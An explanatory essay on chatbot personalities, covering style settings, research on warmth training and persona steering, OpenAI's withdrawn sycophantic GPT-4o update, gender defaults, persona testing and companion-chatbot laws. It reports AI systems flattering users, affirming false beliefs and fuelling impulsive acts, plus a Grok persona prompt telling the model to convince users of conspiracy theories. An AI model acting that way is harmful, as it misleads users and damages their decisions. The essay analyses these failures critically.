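ChatGPT has a default style and six alternatives: professional, friendly, candid, quirky, efficient and cynical. The chosen style applies to conversation but not to things like code or a draft email, and a user's saved memories can override it. Users can adjust ChatGPT's warmth and enthusiasm separately (The Decoder, *ChatGPT gets tone controls*). These settings arrived in December 2025 (Komando, 2026, *These settings make ChatGPT stop sounding like a cheerleader*).

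OpenAI's sample answers for different styles differ in their advice as well as their tone. For a request for quick advice before a big presentation, the answer in the default style recommends a slow breath, eye contact and a pause, while the one in the efficient style recommends choosing one core message and repeating it. Both are sensible, but the first better suits a nervous speaker and the second an unprepared one. OpenAI gives only one answer per style, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

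Amazon offers four styles for its assistant Alexa+, called Brief, Chill, Sweet and Sassy. Each is a combination of settings on five dimensions: expressiveness, emotional openness, formality, directness and humor. Sassy includes censored swearing, and Amazon disables it when a device is in children's mode. The five dimensions overlap a little with extraversion and agreeableness, but none of them corresponds to conscientiousness. Amazon sells the styles as ways of talking and doesn't promise that Sweet will be more careful than Chill.

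Companion apps go further, because the character is the product. A new user of Replika chooses the companion's gender, 3D avatar, hairstyle, skin tone and name. The user can also make it a friend, a romantic partner, a sibling or a mentor, and each option sets the tone of the chats, according to Replika's *How do I change my relationship status*. Users can buy personality traits, such as "Sassy", with coins or gems, according to Replika's *How do Traits and Interests work*. They earn coins by logging in every day or completing quests, according to Hwb, the Welsh government's education site. Users can change the companion's gender later, and Replika says the companion will keep its memories and the relationship.

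Some characters come with instructions to influence the user as well as to speak in a certain tone. 404 Media reported in *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* that the website of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had exposed the prompts for characters including a doctor, a therapist and a romantic anime girl called Ani. The prompt for another character, a "crazy conspiracist", included an explicit instruction to convince users that conspiracy theories were true.

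OpenAI's *Shaping your agent's personality*, a guide for developers who write their own persona prompts, also blurs the line between tone and conduct. It describes personality as a way to control how a model communicates, but its sample prompt for a "fact-based" personality includes instructions about conduct. The prompt tells the model not to agree with claims that conflict with the evidence and not to guess when information is missing. OpenAI recommends this personality for coaching, among other uses, and for a coach those instructions matter more than the rest of the prompt.

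### What steering does to test scores

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities*, tested whether personality affects how many problems a model solves or only its tone. They used eight small open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. In each network, they identified units that were more active in text expressing a high or low level of a Big Five trait, then strengthened some and suppressed others while the model worked, rather than using persona prompts. This gave ten personalities, a high and a low version of each trait, which they compared with the unmodified model on six benchmarks.

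In the four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten personalities raised scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, by an average of 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points. All ten also lowered scores on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The introverted version lost the most, dropping 39.5 points from the unmodified models' average of about 62.

Chen and colleagues attribute these results to personality, but the pattern suggests that altering the network is itself the cause. If the introverted and extraverted versions both follow instructions better than the original model, neither trait can be the reason, whereas the alteration is common to both. A loss of 39.5 points also looks more like damage than like a shy character's way of reasoning. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to alter the same number of randomly chosen units and see whether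 the scores changed as much.

Comparing the high and low versions of a trait avoids part of this problem, because both involve interference. High openness beat low openness by 11.2 points on average, high extraversion beat low extraversion by 10.4, and low neuroticism beat high neuroticism by 1.9. Chen and colleagues report that 14 of 19 such comparisons went in the direction expected from research on people. If each comparison were equally likely to go either way, 14 or more would do so about 3% of the time, but that calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, and they aren't. The paper's separate results for individual traits also don't add up to 19.

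The paper also proposes matching the personality to the question. The program finds the most similar question in its records and recommends every personality that solved it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this method scored 52%, compared with 42% for the best single personality. However, the researchers counted a question as solved if *any* of the recommended personalities got it right. GPQA has four options per question, so if three personalities guessed independently, at least one would be right 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the time. The improvement is therefore not evidence that matching personalities to questions works.

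The most useful result for products is probably about model size. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the effects on reasoning and mathematics were largest at 7 billion parameters and close to noise at 14 billion, while the effects on instruction-following persisted. Commercial assistants are mostly much larger than that, and their makers usually set the personality through a prompt or training, so a company has little reason to fear that a cheerful personality will make its assistant worse at arithmetic.

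### What warmth does to accuracy

A model can keep its abilities but use them differently when a user is upset or mistaken. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models to sound warmer and found that they made more mistakes. The models were GPT-4o and four open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

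The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one with more empathy, informality and validation, while instructing it to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. They trained each model on the rewritten replies, then gave the original and warm versions the same questions: 500 each on trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation.

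| Test | Extra wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, warmth training added an average of 7.4 percentage points to the error rate. The paper's summary gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points, which seems to describe the harder conditions, in which the user also said something personal or stated a false belief.

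Those conditions matter most for a companion or a coach. When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the gap shrank to 5.2. The gap was 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer, such as London for the capital of France, and 12.1 when the user also made an emotional remark. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), where the researchers work, gives the example of coughing to prevent a heart attack. Most models will confirm that it doesn't work, but a warm one may start by calling it "an interesting response".

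Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics (except the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test), so they hadn't generally become less capable.
- They refused harmful requests about as often.
- Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.
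- Three models trained in the same way on *cold* rewrites of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better.

The last check is the most convincing because it rules out the training procedure as the cause. The rewrites could still be partly responsible, since GPT-4o may have softened some corrections while making them friendlier, and the researchers compared only a random 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. If the rewrites were as faithful as intended, the models learned to make errors from mostly correct examples. One explanation is that people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, so a network that learns to play a warmer character picks up that habit too. This fits the view that training selects a character rather than adjusting tone separately.

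Prompting a model to be warm had weaker and less consistent effects than training it to be warm, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama 70B when users stated false beliefs. So a user who turns up a warmth setting may face a smaller risk than someone using an app built on a model trained to be affectionate. The researchers didn't test ChatGPT's own settings, and all five models date from 2024. They expect that developers could train a model to disagree kindly, as a good therapist does, but they haven't shown how well that would work.

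### The update OpenAI withdrew

A year before that study appeared, OpenAI had to withdraw a personality change from ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The company had adjusted GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's default personality "more intuitive and effective", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025. By that Sunday, staff could see that something was wrong, so they changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

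The company traced this to how it had combined its reward signals. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a set of signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a share $w$ of the total weight, the two rewards are

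$$R_{\text{honest}} = 0.8 - 0.3w \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.6 + 0.3w$$

The honest reply scores higher overall as long as $w$ is below one third. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody asked for it and the main signal still gives the honest reply a higher score.

OpenAI's real signals are more complicated, and the company called its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and OpenAI has not published a test that separates their effects. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The company released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease. It later called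 this the wrong decision and said it would treat personality problems as a reason to stop future releases.

A second case is much less serious but better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins. ChatGPT used to have a "Nerdy" style, and the reward used to train it accidentally favoured metaphors with creatures in them. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were nearly 80 times as common per response in Nerdy as in the other styles. During training, though, mentions rose by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it.

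OpenAI retired the style in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and still had the habit of mentioning goblins. The goblins are harmless, but it is worrying that rewarding an optional style changed the responses given to users who had never selected it. A tendency to flatter could presumably spread the same way, and it would be harder to find with a word search.

### What personality does to users

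User ratings are a poor safeguard against sycophancy because people like it. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes experiments, published in *Science*, on advice about personal conflicts. The chatbots were 49% more likely than people to affirm the user's point of view. Participants who got advice from a sycophantic chatbot became less willing to apologise and more convinced they were right. They also preferred the sycophantic chatbot to a more direct one, even when its advice was bad.

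The companion app Replika has a slogan that ends "Always on your side", as quoted by Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. A model that has learned from users' approval may not be able to take their side and still tell them when they have behaved badly, as a friend can.

The evidence on attachment is less clear. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI ran a four-week randomised trial with 981 people, who used ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage faded among heavy users, especially with the neutral voice. So the more expressive personality wasn't clearly more harmful. People who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers didn't assign how much each person used it, though,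 and lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

There is even less controlled evidence about gender. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* reports a 40-person experiment in which assistants with feminine, masculine or ambiguous voices made mistakes and then apologised or offered compensation. Men preferred an apologetic feminine assistant to an apologetic masculine one. The experiment had few participants for its many conditions, so the result is better grounds for a larger experiment than for product design. People may also react differently to text than to voices.

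### Female by default

That preference for a woman's apology is close to what UNESCO warned about in a 2019 report, *I'd Blush If I Could*. The title was Siri's reply to a user's sexist insult. Most leading voice assistants then had female voices by default, and several had female names. UNESCO argued that an assistant that sounds like a woman, obeys every order and responds to abuse with a joke reinforces the idea that women are there to help and to put up with abuse. It called on companies to stop making assistants female by default.

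It was easy to verify that the products were mostly female and often submissive. The claim that this changes how people treat women is plausible but much harder to test, because attitudes change slowly and for many other reasons.

Companies have since changed the most obvious features. Apple rewrote Siri's reply to the insult in 2019, and since 2021 it has asked English-speaking users to pick a voice when they set up a device, instead of giving them a female one. Alexa+ has four masculine and four feminine voices, according to Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now lets you customize its personality*. But Amazon has kept the name Alexa and still refers to the assistant as "her", as in its promise that the new styles will adapt Alexa's tone "without changing her capabilities".

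Letting users choose a chatbot's personality and gender has several advantages. No single voice or manner suits everyone, and a company that picks one gender for all its customers makes a statement even if it doesn't mean to. Some people have practical reasons to care, such as preferring to discuss menstruation with a female character. Most people never open the settings, so an assistant that asks at the start gives more of them a choice.

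However, letting customers choose a voice doesn't change how the assistant behaves, and UNESCO objected to assistants' submissiveness as well as their voices. A company could offer equal numbers of male and female voices for an assistant that still apologises for everything. Letting customers choose may also reproduce the stereotype, if they mostly pick women for assistants and men for advisers. People's preference for sycophantic advice also shows that they don't always choose what is good for them, so letting them choose a chatbot's gender is easier to defend than letting them choose how honest it should be.

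### Testing a "calm, conscientious female health coach"

Suppose a company wants to sell a health coach under that description. It writes a persona prompt, gives the persona the BFI, and gets the scores it hoped for: 4.7 for conscientiousness and 2.0 for neuroticism.

The scores are almost the same as GPT-5's without any persona, which were 4.69 and 2.11, so the prompt may have had no effect. If it did have one, the company can't learn from the questionnaire whether customers will see it, since models' descriptions of themselves have mostly failed to predict their behavior. The BFI also has no items about gender.

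A better approach begins by asking what each word should mean to a customer.

| Word | BFI item | What to check in conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Is relaxed, handles stress well | Doesn't add to a frightened user's alarm, but still sends someone with chest pain to emergency care at once |
| Conscientious | Does a thorough job | Asks about medicines and illnesses before suggesting a diet, remembers an allergy mentioned earlier, corrects false beliefs, admits uncertainty |
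| Female | None | Users perceive the coach as intended, and the advice stays the same if the prompt says "male" or leaves gender out |

"Calm" is the word most likely to cause trouble. On a questionnaire, less worry counts as better, or at least as calmer, but a coach that calmly tells someone to rest when they need an ambulance has failed. The test conversations therefore have to include cases that call for an urgent response.

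The company could then collect several hundred realistic opening messages and write each in four versions: a plain question, the question with an expression of sadness, the question with a false belief, and the question with both. Ibrahim and colleagues' results suggest that testing only the plain version would miss much of the damage. The company should send every version to the full persona, the same persona without a gender, and the default assistant. Clinicians who don't know which of the three wrote a reply would judge whether it is safe and correct, while ordinary users could judge whether it seems calm. Some conversations should run for dozens of turns, because personas can drift.

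The comparison with the default assistant shows what the personality costs. If the default makes unsafe errors in 10% of conversations and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, it needs about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.15 \times 0.85)}{0.05^2} \approx 680$$

conversations per version, or somewhat fewer if it compares replies to the same messages. That is a lot of work for clinicians, but a company can afford it more easily than a university can.

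Detecting rare failures takes even more conversations. Suppose the coach handles 300 emergencies correctly. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of seeing no failures would be $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. So a perfect record in 300 conversations is still compatible with one failure in every hundred. At that rate, if 10,000 people a year came to the coach with an emergency, it would fail about 100 of them.

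The company also has to decide how to make the coach female. A name, a voice and a pronoun will show users the coach's gender without affecting what it knows. Asking the model to write in a more feminine way will probably produce longer, warmer messages with more endearments, and warmth made models worse at medical questions. The company can test for this problem by comparing versions with and without a gender. If the female coach corrects fewer false beliefs, customers are getting worse advice because of the stereotype.

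These test results apply to only one version of one model. The coach's behavior can change if the company switches to a new model or the model is trained with a new reward, even if the persona prompt stays the same, so the company would have to repeat at least the safety tests after every update. OpenAI's guide for developers gives similar general advice to start with a minimal personality, validate it with tests, and change it deliberately.

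### Rules on companion chatbots and disclosure

The company would also have to find out whether its coach counts as a companion chatbot under California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026. The law covers systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. A coach that remembers its users and asks how they are feeling could well be covered, even if the company thinks of it as a health product.

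Under that law, the operator must make clear that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and suggest a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The rules for minors apply only if the operator knows the user is one. Replika asks users for their date of birth but doesn't verify their age, according to Hwb, so a child can enter a false date.

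New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025. For users of any age, it requires a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and a notice that the user isn't talking to a human. The notice must appear at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

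Another California law, AB 489, bars AI products from implying that their advice comes from a licensed health professional. Calling this coach "Nurse Emma" would therefore be risky, while "Emma" would not. Grok's "doctor" character may carry the same risk.

Regulators and reviewers have focused on minors, self-harm and deception. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), for instance, tested Grok and its companions with accounts for 13- to 17-year-olds and rated the overall risk "unacceptable". None of the companion and disclosure rules described here requires a company to show that a chatbot has the personality it is advertised as having. A customer whose "conscientious" coach turns out to be careless would have to rely on the ordinary law against misleading advertising.
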